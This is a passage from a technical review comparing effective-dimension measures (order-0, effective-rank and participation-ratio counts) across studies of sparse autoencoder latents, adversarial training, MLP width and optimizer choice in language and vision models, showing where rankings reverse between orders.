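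Rare latents are also the least reproducible. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear when they retrained the SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents mostly responded to uncommon surface forms of text and had weak individual effects. If their shares are small, they affect the feature count mainly at order 0.

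Dense latents are at the other extreme. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Their density comes from the network's activations and not, as many researchers had suspected, from the training of the SAE. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed from the activations all the directions that dense latents spanned, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

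Some dense latents have a clear function, such as tracking a token's position in its sentence or regulating how uncertain the model's prediction is. Twenty-one of the dense latents at layer 25 promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. These make up 20 per cent of the dense latents at that layer, so there are about 105 in total. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they average more than ten firings per token. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

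Dense latents add almost nothing to the count at order 0 but can greatly lower it at order 2, as the last row of the table shows. The size of the drop depends on how shares are measured. With shares of firings, the count cannot fall below k; with shares of summed activation, the drop depends on how strongly the latents fire. The fraction of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B is steady through the middle layers and rises in the last two. This could lower the order-2 counts of those two layers relative to the others, but the published frequencies alone are not enough to compute the effect on activation shares.

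Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of the same line. Counting such a pair as one feature instead of two matters at order 2 if both latents have large shares. Two latents with shares of 0.1 each add a total of 0.02 to the sum of squares, while a single latent with a share of 0.2 adds 0.04.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to make a mistake. Adversarial training includes such examples in the training data. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these examples, because an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

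Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, linked robustness to less superposition in toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons. They measured superposition by the sum of squared weights per neuron. They had no direct measure for ResNet-18, an image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of SAEs. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust models better, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. But an SAE with a fixed number of active latents would also do better if a network concentrated its activation in fewer features while still representing the others weakly.

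Bereska and colleagues found that training with attacks could raise or lower F. They trained networks of several sizes on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), using attacks of increasing strength. F grew to as much as twice its original value when the networks had two classes to tell apart, and shrank by up to 60 per cent when they had ten. With three classes, it often rose under weak attacks and fell under strong ones. The reductions were larger for clothing than for digits, which are easier to classify.

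Capacity had the opposite effect. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the gain in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add defensive features when they have spare capacity and prune existing features when they don't.

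Different measures may explain some of the conflict with Gorton and Lewis, but the datasets, attacks and SAEs differed too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used something close to an order-0 count on toy models the same size as Gorton and Lewis's, counting a feature as represented if its weight vector was longer than 0.01. Adversarial training reduced the number of represented features at all four sparsity levels, though Elimadi had picked that range because the effect was consistent there.

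In a second experiment, Elimadi gave 30 features an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. At the two highest sparsity levels, the standard model kept all 100 features and the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. Suppose that an SAE recovered every represented feature at its input strength. The counts would be:

| Model and share | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
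|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, summed activation | 100 | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| Standard, squared activation | 100 | 30.6 | 30.2 |
| Adversarially trained, either share | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The loss is 70 per cent at order 0, 27 per cent at order 1 with summed activation, and less than 1 per cent at order 2 with squared activation. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but at order 2 the adversarially trained model would have had the higher count if it had also gained one or two strong features.

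### Which results could reverse

A count never rises with the order, so some of Bereska and colleagues' conclusions at order 1 also hold at lower orders, and others at higher orders. Pythia's MLP 1 has more features than neurons at order 1, so it must also have more at order 0, but it may not at order 2. For the algorithmic tasks, ψ is at or below 1 at order 1, and therefore at order 2. It could exceed 1 at order 0 if enough weak latents fire alongside the 10 or 12 effective features.

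Changes in F, by contrast, can reverse at another diversity order. Suppose that a layer has one latent with a share of 0.3 and 140 latents with shares of 0.005 each before dropout, and 29 equally strong latents afterwards. F falls from 58.6 to 29, but the order-2 count rises from 10.7 to 29 because the dominant latent has gone. The drop at grokking, the ranking of Pythia's layers and both effects of adversarial training could also reverse at another order. Counting the latents that fire provides one check. If F after adversarial training exceeds the number that fired before it, the order-0 count must have risen too.

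Settling the other cases would require each latent's summed activation for every layer, attack strength and training run. Bereska and colleagues' method already computes these sums to calculate F, so publishing them would let anyone draw the full diversity profiles or run the majorization check. Recording each latent's number of firings and sum of squared activations as well would show whether the choice of share matters. Each network would also need several SAEs, to distinguish a real crossing from variation between SAEs.

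The same data would test the explanation of the adversarial results. F can double because more latents fire or because activation is spread more evenly across the same latents. If F rose while the order-0 count did not change, the network would have redistributed activation among the latents it already used, and the claim that it adds defensive features would lose its main support.

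## Comparing networks of different width

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* gives order-1 and order-2 counts for the covariance spectra of 24 language models that differ in size and width. In a fifth of the comparisons between two widths of the same base model, one width has more dimensions at order 1 and the other has more at order 2.

### Eight widths in three sizes

Jha and Reagen studied how much of a wider layer a language model uses. They trained LLaMA-style models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. Each MLP block in these models expands a vector of d entries into a hidden layer of D neurons, then shrinks it back to d entries. They used three base models, with nominally 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and trained eight versions of each, with D ranging from d to 8d. In the smallest model d is 512, and in the other two it is 768. They recorded the hidden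 layer's activations on a batch of tokens and computed the effective rank (order 1) and the participation ratio (order 2) from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.

| Width D | 70M, order 1 | 70M, order 2 | 130M, order 1 | 130M, order 2 | 250M, order 1 | 250M, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 112 | 11 | 135 | 14 | 221 | 20 |
| 2d | 274 | 21 | 442 | 30 | 655 | 65 |
| 2.67d | 271 | 14 | 525 | 32 | 514 | 26 |
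| 4d | 338 | 13 | 582 | 25 | 717 | 29 |
| 5d | 293 | 10 | 1,184 | 50 | 1,136 | 59 |
| 6d | 344 | 11 | 964 | 31 | 764 | 23 |
| 7d | 955 | 48 | 1,521 | 76 | 1,593 | 66 |
| 8d | 975 | 46 | 1,257 | 53 | 1,777 | 80 |

In the 250M model, going from 2d to 6d raises the order-1 count from 655 to 764 and cuts the order-2 count from 65 to 23. In the 70M model, going from 2d to 4d raises the order-1 count from 274 to 338 and cuts the order-2 count from 21 to 13.

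Each base model has 28 pairs of widths, so there are 84 in all. In 17 of them, the wider layer has the higher count at order 1 and the lower count at order 2. Nine of these are in the 70M model, three in the 130M and five in the 250M. The opposite reversal never occurs. Many of the 17 reversals are slight, and both counts change by at least 10 per cent in only seven.

The plotted counts are medians over a model's layers. The table probably lists medians too, because refitting the scaling exponents to it gives nearly the published values. The medians at orders 1 and 2 can come from different layers, so a reversal between medians does not prove that any single layer reversed.

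### How noisy the counts are

Jha and Reagen fitted a power law to each column, so that the count is proportional to the width D raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that the count grows in proportion to the width, and an exponent of 0 means that it does not grow. The last column below comes from fitting a power law to the ratio of the two counts in the table above.

| Model | Exponent at order 1 | Exponent at order 2 | Exponent of the ratio |
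|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.46 ± 0.23 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.47 ± 0.33 |

The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals for a line fitted to eight points. At order 2, the intervals for the 70M and 250M models are wide enough to include both no growth in the count and growth in proportion to width.

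The ratio of the order-1 count to the order-2 count has an exponent clearly above zero in all three models, so the order-1 count grows faster, even though neither count's exponent is known precisely. The intervals for the two exponents overlap in every model, but overlap is a poor test of whether they differ because both counts come from the same trained networks. A network with an unusually high count at one order tends to have a high count at the other, and taking the ratio cancels much of this shared variation.

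A power law still fits the ratio poorly. In all three models, the ratio rises from about 10 at width d to 31–33 at 6d, then falls to 20–24 at 7d and 8d. The large reversal in the 250M model depends on the peak at 6d. If we compare 2d with 8d instead, both counts rise.

The table has one value per model and width, so it cannot show how much a count would vary between training runs of the same network. The ranking of the widths also changes during training, more often at order 2 than at order 1. The exponents may depend on the optimizer, which Jha and Reagen (2026) study in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*.

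### Weak directions first

Jha and Reagen call the pattern "tail-first growth". In their reading, extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions levels off early.

Part of the asymmetry would appear even if the shape of the spectrum never changed, because lengthening any long, steadily decaying tail raises the order-2 count more slowly than the order-1 count. If the eigenvalues followed an exact Zipf's law at every width, for example, going from 768 to 6,144 directions would raise the order-1 count from 152 to 552 and the order-2 count from 32 to 53. The growth exponents would be about 0.62 and 0.24.

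But adding weak directions cannot explain why the order-2 count sometimes falls. If weak new directions take some of the variance and the old ones keep their relative proportions, every old share shrinks, so the sum of squared shares falls and the count rises. For the count to fall from 65, at least one new direction would need a share above 1/65, which is too large to call weak. The leading directions must therefore hold a larger share of the variance at 6d than at 2d.

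A simple spectrum with one strong direction and many equal weak ones can reproduce both counts of the 250M model:

| Width | Share of the strong direction | Number of weak directions | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 12% | 1,050 | 655 | 65 |
| 6d | 21% | 2,290 | 764 | 23 |

Real spectra are less tidy, but a similar pattern must appear at both ends. The wider network has more weak directions, and its strongest directions are more dominant.

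The models above apply layer normalisation, which rescales activation vectors, before each block. Jha and Reagen repeated the experiment with normalisation in different places. The order-2 exponent was below the order-1 exponent in all eight combinations of model size and placement for which they could fit exponents. The gap was smallest in the 70M model with normalisation after each block (0.56 against 0.71), but the intervals are too wide to rank the placements.

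In the 250M model, normalising after each block made training fail at 2.67d and above. Nearly all the variance ended up in one or two directions. The counts at orders 1 and 2 are then both tiny, and the choice between them hardly matters.

### One index from two counts

Because Jha and Reagen consider either count misleading by itself, they combine the two. They rescale each count to run from 0 to 1, as (count − 1)/(D − 1), take the harmonic mean of the two results, and convert that back into a number of dimensions, which they call eDim. The width cancels out. If E is the order-1 count and P the order-2 count,

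eDim = 1 + 2(E − 1)(P − 1) / ((E − 1) + (P − 1))

For the 250M model at 6d, this gives 1 + 2 × 763 × 22/785, or 44.

eDim is less of a compromise between E and P than it appears. Because P never exceeds E, eDim − 1 always lies between P − 1 and twice P − 1. When E is at least ten times P, as in nearly all these models, eDim is close to twice the order-2 count. Doubling E at 6d would raise eDim by only 0.6. In 16 of the 17 reversals, the published eDim moves in the same direction as the order-2 count. Because eDim is a harmonic mean, it rises when either count does, although Jha and Reagen write that it increases only when both improve.

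They use the index to argue that once a layer is about 2.67d to 4d wide, widening it further brings diminishing returns. Their figures for the 250M model do not fit this claim well: eDim is 49 at 2.67d, 56 at 4d, 44 at 6d and 153 at 8d.

Perplexity gives an outside check on these counts. It is the effective number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when predicting the next one, so lower is better. Jha and Reagen report it for widths d, 2.67d, 4d and 6d. It falls at every step in all three models, from 26.7 to 22.5 in the 250M model. The order-1 count rises at every step, but the order-2 count is slightly lower at 6d than at 2.67d in all three models, even though the wider networks predict better. This is weak evidence for preferring order 1, because wider models also have more parameters, and anything that grows with width would track perplexity equally well.

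Jha and Reagen also divide the counts by the width to see what fraction of a layer the network uses. This removes all 17 reversals, because in each one the order-1 count grew by a smaller factor than the width, but about 20 new ones appear. For example, in the 130M model, going from d to 8d raises the order-1 count per neuron from 0.18 to 0.20 and lowers the order-2 count per neuron from 0.018 to 0.009. Bereska and colleagues' ψ is also a count per neuron, so comparing ψ between widths can give a different result from comparing F.

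### Order 0 and the cut-off

Order 0 would add little to the table. Almost every direction in a trained layer has some variance, if only from noise and rounding, so with enough tokens all D eigenvalues are above zero. The order-0 count is then simply D, which the experimenter chose. With fewer tokens than neurons, it is at most the number of tokens minus one. (Finite samples distort the participation ratio as well, the subject of *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025).)

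Researchers therefore count only the values above a cut-off. With a long tail, the answer depends heavily on where they put it. Jha and Reagen describe typical LLaMA activations by a power law with an exponent between 1.1 and 1.3. Take an exponent of 1.2 and 3,072 directions:

| Cut-off, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Order-0 count |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 316 |
| 0.0001 | 2,154 |
| 0.00001 | 3,072 |

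In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a covariance matrix of gradients to predict whether a language model can answer a question. The matrix's rank rose from 269 to 299 when they lowered the cut-off from 0.0001 to 0.00001. They switched to the stable rank, which needs no cut-off but moves the count from order 0 to order infinity.

Another solution is to report several cut-offs. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the rank at a cut-off of 0.0001 and checks it at two lower ones. It also reports how many directions account for 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the sum of squared singular values.

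Even a standard rule for the cut-off can make the count depend on sample size. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) quotes a rule that sets the cut-off by multiplying the largest singular value by the longer side of the data matrix and by about 10⁻⁷. With the paper's 25,600 samples, the cut-off is 0.26 per cent of the largest singular value, and doubling the sample would double that percentage.

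### Singular values or eigenvalues

Garrido and colleagues avoid the cut-off by using the exponential of an entropy, but they calculate the shares from singular values instead of eigenvalues. For the participation ratio, the effect of this switch is exact. Let σᵢ be the singular values of the centred activations, so that the eigenvalue shares are pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². At order ½, the exponent 1/(1−q) is 2, and the count of the eigenvalues is

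D(½) = (Σ √pᵢ)² = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

The right-hand side is the participation ratio of the singular values, so putting singular values into the usual formula gives the order-½ count of the covariance spectrum instead of the order-2 count.

This can reverse a ranking completely. If the shares of the three invented layers A, B and C were eigenvalue shares, their participation ratios would be:

| Layer | From eigenvalues (order 2) | From singular values (order ½) |
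|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 24.5 | 663 |
| C | 30.9 | 217 |

The entropy (order-1) count of the singular values does not equal the eigenvalues' count at any fixed order. It is never below the eigenvalues' order-½ count, because that count equals the order-2 count of the singular values, and an order-1 count is never below an order-2 count of the same shares. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, also distinguishes the entropy count of the singular values from the participation ratio of their squares.

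The original definition allows both readings. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli normalise the singular values of any matrix and take the exponential of their entropy. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues, so the result is the order-1 count of the spectrum, which is how Clark and colleagues describe the definition. Roy and Vetterli's interpretation also supports this reading. They show that the count is the average number of significant dimensions of a random vector whose variances are the singular values, so each share is a share of variance.

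RankMe instead applies the formula to a matrix whose rows are an image model's output vectors, or embeddings, with one row per image. The singular values of this matrix behave like standard deviations rather than variances, so Roy and Vetterli's interpretation no longer describes the variance of the embeddings. Jha and Reagen cite RankMe as a source for their soft rank but use covariance eigenvalues, so the two papers' counts are not comparable.

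Other names also don't indicate the order used. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio of the squared singular values, which is an order-2 count. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, define the "nuclear rank" of a gradient by the formula for D(½) above.

A mismatch of this kind may lie behind an apparent reversal in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). It reports both measures for the blocks of TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, averaged over 49 datasets and five random seeds:

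| Block | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 1.87 |
| 11 | 25.2 | 3.25 |

From block 0 to block 11, the effective rank falls and the participation ratio rises. This would be better evidence of a reversal than any single pair in the width study, since it averages over many runs. However, a spectrum with an order-2 count of 2.53 needs at least about 3,600 directions to have an order-1 count of 40.4. Averaging over datasets lowers that minimum only to about 1,100. If the blocks are narrower than that, the two columns must be computed from different shares, and the reversal does not compare two orders of the same profile.

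### When orders 1 and 2 agree

Clark and colleagues, who study recurrent networks, regard the choice between the two orders as minor. They consider spectra in which the i-th share is proportional to f(i/L), where f is a smoothly decaying curve and L sets how far it stretches. Increasing L multiplies both counts by the same factor. For an exponential curve, the order-1 count is 2.72L and the order-2 count is 2L, so their ratio is 1.36 for any L. If two networks' spectra differ only in L, both orders give the same ranking.

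The argument holds only if both spectra have the same shape. In Jha and Reagen's models the ratio ranges from about 10 to 33, so their spectra can't all be stretched copies of one curve. The argument also doesn't apply to power laws, because stretching a power law multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, which leaves the shares unchanged.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies both measures to text embeddings and states that they often agree qualitatively but can differ in size when the tail is heavy.

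*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) ranked language models by the order-1 and order-2 counts of a matrix of similarities between each model's layers. Both counts gave the same ranking, as did two other methods. But such a matrix has only one eigenvalue per layer, which leaves little room for a tail of small eigenvalues. If the order-2 count is 2, the order-1 count can be at most 5 with 32 eigenvalues, but it can reach 22 with the 4,608 eigenvalues of a 6d layer in the 250M model. Agreement on small matrices is therefore weak evidence that the two orders will agree on wide layers.

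## Comparing optimizers and stages of training

In the width study, Jha and Reagen trained every network with the same optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Their *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* varies the optimizer and keeps the architecture fixed. A few pairs of optimizers swap ranks between orders 1 and 2, but the gaps in those pairs are small compared with the noise. The largest gaps have the same sign at both orders.

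### Exponents and counts

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon treats the change to a weight matrix as a whole and makes it roughly orthogonal, so it is about equally strong in every direction. NorMuon does the same and then rescales the change for each neuron. Dion limits the rank of the orthogonal change. Dion (1/2) uses half of the full rank, and Dion (1/16) uses a sixteenth.

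Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with MLP hidden layers of different widths on educational web text. For each optimizer, they trained eight versions of a base model with 160 million parameters, with widths from d to 8d (d is 768), and four versions of one with 350 million, with widths from d to 4d (d is 1,024). They computed the order-1 and order-2 counts of each hidden layer's covariance spectrum and averaged each count over the layers.

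They also computed the counts separately for frequent, mid-frequency and rare tokens. Each group makes up about a third of the text, but the groups contain 30, 1,215 and 49,059 distinct tokens, respectively.

As in the width study, the main results are growth exponents. An exponent of 0.5 means that an eightfold increase in width multiplies the count by 2.8. The exponent does not depend on the initial count, so one optimizer can have a higher exponent than another but a lower count.

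In the 350M models, the order-2 count grows faster with width under Muon than under Dion (1/16), but Muon probably has the lower count in the narrowest network. At width 4d, the median count over layers is 864 with Muon and 799 with Dion, and the growth exponents are 1.21 and 0.53. Extrapolating both trends back to width d gives about 160 for Muon and 380 for Dion. These estimates are rough because the exponents come from averages over layers instead of medians.

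### Which optimizers swap places

The exponents for the 160M models are:

| Optimizer | Frequent, order 1 | Frequent, order 2 | Mid-frequency, order 1 | Mid-frequency, order 2 | Rare, order 1 | Rare, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| NorMuon | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Dion (1/2) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
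| Dion (1/16) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Five optimizers form ten pairs, so the three token groups give 30 comparisons, four of which reverse between orders 1 and 2. On frequent tokens, the top three at order 2 are Muon, Dion (1/2) and NorMuon, and the same three rank in the opposite sequence at order 1. On rare tokens, AdamW is slightly ahead of Dion (1/16) at order 2 and behind it at order 1. The mid-frequency ranking is the same at both orders.

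None of the four reversals is statistically secure. On frequent tokens, the top three exponents at order 1 differ by less than 0.02. The gaps are larger at order 2, but a power law explains only about half of the variation between widths. Jha and Reagen publish margins of error for AdamW and Dion that match 95 per cent confidence intervals. The same calculation gives 0.59 ± 0.54 for Muon and 0.43 ± 0.47 for NorMuon. On rare tokens, the order-2 exponents are 0.44 ± 0.31 for AdamW and 0.40 ± 0.04 for Dion (1/16), so either could be higher. The order-1 gap of 0.10 is about as large as its margin of error.

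Jha and Reagen trained each combination of optimizer and width only once. Because each width is a separate run, some of the variation between runs appears as scatter around the fitted line, and the margins partly cover it. Repeating the fits under other conditions is a better check. The next table shows the difference between the two exponents in each pair. A reversal occurs when this difference has opposite signs at the two orders.

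| Models | Muon minus NorMuon, frequent tokens, order 1 | Order 2 | AdamW minus Dion (1/16), rare tokens, order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, main runs | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 160M, medians of single-layer fits | −0.03 | +0.08 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 160M, 6 attention heads instead of 12 | +0.54 | +0.76 | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| 350M | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The reversal between Muon and NorMuon reappears in the 350M models, though a line fitted to only four widths can have a margin of 0.9 even when it explains 93 per cent of the variation. The paper gives the difference between NorMuon's two exponents at this size as −0.045 in a table and +0.045 in the text, but Muon trails at order 1 either way. Muon leads at both orders with six attention heads, and also in the 350M models when Jha and Reagen remove the rotary embedding, which supplies information about token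 positions.

The reversal between AdamW and Dion (1/16) is even less stable. It disappears in the 350M models and depends on AdamW's learning rate. AdamW leads at order 2 with the default rate of 0.003, but trails at both orders with rates of 0.001 and 0.006.

The ranking of AdamW's learning rates by exponent also reverses between order 1 and order 2. On mid-frequency tokens, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 and then 0.006 raises the order-2 exponent from 0.00 to 0.24 and then 0.28, but lowers the order-1 exponent from 0.52 to 0.45 and then 0.36. The order-2 fits are again poor, explaining at most 36 per cent of the variation.

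The gap between AdamW and Muon is much more robust. Muon has the higher exponent at both orders in all three token groups. Across three learning rates on rare tokens, Muon's lowest order-2 exponent is 0.80 and AdamW's highest is 0.44. At order 1, the figures are 0.91 and 0.70. Muon's exponent is also higher in the 350M models, at 1.13 against 0.39 for order 2 and 1.00 against 0.58 for order 1. The gap is larger at order 2 both on rare tokens and in the 350M models.

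Effects of other training settings can be mistaken for effects of the optimizer. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and computed an order-1 count from the singular values of the unembedding matrix. This matrix turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Larger batches raised the count and weaker weight decay lowered it, without a consistent effect on performance. The count could differ by a factor of two between models of the same size with nearly equal loss. The count for the final layer's activations varied much less. Jha and Reagen used the same batch size and weight decay for every optimizer, so these two settings cannot explain the gap they found between optimizers.

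### Counts at orders from 0.5 to 5

Jha and Reagen also computed the counts themselves at six orders (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5) for the 350M models at width 4d. They measured each hidden layer before and after its activation function, which here squares positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero.

Before the activation function, the ranking of optimizers by feature count, from highest to lowest, is the same at all six orders: NorMuon, Muon, Dion (1/2), Dion (1/16), AdamW. This is also their ranking by perplexity, from best to worst. At order 2, the counts range from 177 for NorMuon to 28 for AdamW.

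Afterwards the ranking is different, and it depends on the order. Dion (1/2) has the highest count at every tested order from 1 upwards, with 989 at order 2. AdamW has the lowest at order 2, with 547. The three optimizers in between change places:

| Optimizer | Before, order 2 | Before, order 5 | After, order 2 | After, order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 165 | 68 | 864 | 217 |
| NorMuon | 177 | 71 | 811 | 199 |
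| Dion (1/16) | 85 | 32 | 799 | 222 |

Dion (1/16) has the lowest count of the three at order 2 and the highest at order 5. This reversal is in the measured counts and does not depend on a fitted exponent, but it is small. Dion is 2 per cent below NorMuon at order 2 and 2 per cent above Muon at order 5. The figures are medians over 24 layers from single training runs, and the layers vary a great deal. With AdamW, for example, the median count at order 2 is about 20 times higher after the activation function than before it, but when the ratio is calculated for each layer, the median ratio is 52.

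The stable ranking before the activation function is probably the more reliable result, since NorMuon's count there is more than six times AdamW's at order 2 and more than three times at order 1. Where researchers measure a layer can also matter more than the order they choose. For example, Dion (1/2) ranks third at every order before the activation function, but after it ranks first at order 1 and above.

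### Training AdamW for longer

Jha and Reagen tested whether AdamW's exponents were low only because its networks needed more training. They trained the 160M models with AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000. Perplexity improved at every width, but the order-2 exponent for all tokens together fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and the order-1 exponent fell from 0.66 to 0.58. With the exponents from the longer training, increasing the width from d to 8d multiplies the order-1 count by 3.3 and leaves the order-2 count almost unchanged.

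The order-2 exponents are again uncertain. A power law explains 34 per cent of the variation after 6,000 steps and 1 per cent after 12,000. The counts for rare tokens show why the fit breaks down:

| Width | Order 2 at 2,000 steps | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 184 | 196 | 207 | 179 |
| 2d | 239 | 265 | 277 | 185 |
| 4d | 341 | 416 | 404 | 365 |
| 8d | 278 | 394 | 228 | 246 |

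The widest network's order-2 count falls by more than a third between 4,000 and 12,000 steps and ends well below that of the network half its width. The order-1 exponent of 0.53 predicts a 44 per cent rise in the order-1 count when width doubles from 4d to 8d. The wider network therefore probably has the higher order-1 count despite its lower order-2 count, but the published tables have no order-1 counts to confirm this. Those counts would also show whether the widest network's order-1 count rose during training while its order-2 count fell. Jha and Reagen logged their spectral measures every 200 steps, so the data to check this should already exist.

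At every width, AdamW after 12,000 steps has a perplexity within one point of Dion (1/16) after 6,000 steps. Jha and Reagen conclude that equal loss does not imply equal use of a layer. The evidence is much stronger at order 2, where the exponents are 0.03 and 0.50, than at order 1, where they are 0.58 and 0.74, a difference within the margin of error.

### Expansion and compression

Most studies of training over time use a single order. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the OLMo-2 and Pythia families of language models through their saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ran about 15,000 text sequences through the model and took the final layer's activations for the last token of each sequence. They call their measure RankMe, but unlike Garrido and colleagues, they use covariance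 eigenvalues, so it is the order-1 count of the covariance spectrum.

The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the count dropped quickly while the learning rate was warming up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. Li and colleagues call the last two phases "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". They found the same sequence in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers, and with different datasets, sample sizes and sequence lengths.

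During the expansion, the models' predictions moved closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the compression. Accuracy on the science test SciQ was higher at checkpoints with lower counts (correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models). But accuracy and the count both change during training, so these correlations do not show that compression improves a model. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

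They explain the phases with a simplified classifier. It first separates the common classes, which expands its representation. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it then fits in the rare ones by reusing directions that are already strong. This compression disappeared when they made all classes equally common or gave the model enough dimensions. Their plots follow two eigenvalues. With only two shares, a larger leading share lowers the count at every positive order, so a model that small could not show a reversal.

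Li and colleagues did not compute the order-2 count, but the power law they fitted to the eigenvalues gives some evidence about whether the phases would look the same at that order. The spectrum decayed more slowly during the expansion and faster during the compression. If the power law were exact and the number of directions fixed, faster decay would increase the running total of the largest shares at every step. By the majorization rule, the count would then fall at every positive order. However, real spectra only approximate a power law, and a misfit among the few largest eigenvalues can change the order-2 count considerably. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the phases would look the same at order 2.

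In another of their experiments, removing the ten strongest directions from OLMo-2 7B's final activations lowered its accuracy on SciQ only from 0.970 to 0.966. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.155, which is below chance for questions with four options. This matters for the choice of order because high orders give most weight to the strongest directions, which are hardly needed for this test.

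After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and sometimes with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the count rose during the first two stages and fell during the third. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead report that the count fell at every stage of fine-tuning on examples, from 74 to 58 per cent of the layer's width over four stages. They used all the tokens of a fixed set of texts instead of each sequence's last token, which may explain some of the disagreement. They recommend reporting both orders but give only order 1 for each stage.

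An order-1 result can occasionally settle what happens at order 2. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, applied reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-parameter model that operates web pages. They measured the order-1 count in a late layer on 1,999 recorded states:

| Training | Tasks solved | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49% | 9.2 |
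| Learning rate 0.00001 | 33% | 1.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 0% | 13.9 |

A covariance matrix from 1,999 states has at most 1,998 non-zero eigenvalues. With that many, an order-1 count of 9.2 implies an order-2 count of at least 1.65. At the lower learning rate, the order-2 count can be at most 1.2, so it must have fallen too. At the higher learning rate, the order-1 count rose, and these bounds don't show whether the order-2 count rose or fell. The model trained at that higher rate solved no tasks, so a high count does not guarantee that the network still works.

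*Logic Before Language* (2026) also uses RankMe, comparing ordinary pretraining with a regime that starts with formal logical derivations. In the middle and later stages of language training, the models that started with logic have much lower RankMe values. Their spectra also decay faster, which is consistent with the lower RankMe values, as in Li and colleagues' compression phase.

### Several orders over the same run

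In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) track spectral entropy and the participation ratio while language models train, and compare several optimizers. Converting the entropy to a count would give counts of both orders at every checkpoint, which are needed to search for reversals over time.

In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained one vision transformer to classify images for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and computed the spectra after each epoch from the same 1,000 images. The effective rank and participation ratio rose, and the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance fell, so the counts at orders 1, 2 and infinity all increased. This pattern held in most layers and was strongest in the final representation used for classification. The results come from a single run, and Kapil and Upla describe overall trends, so the counts may have fallen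 briefly between some epochs.

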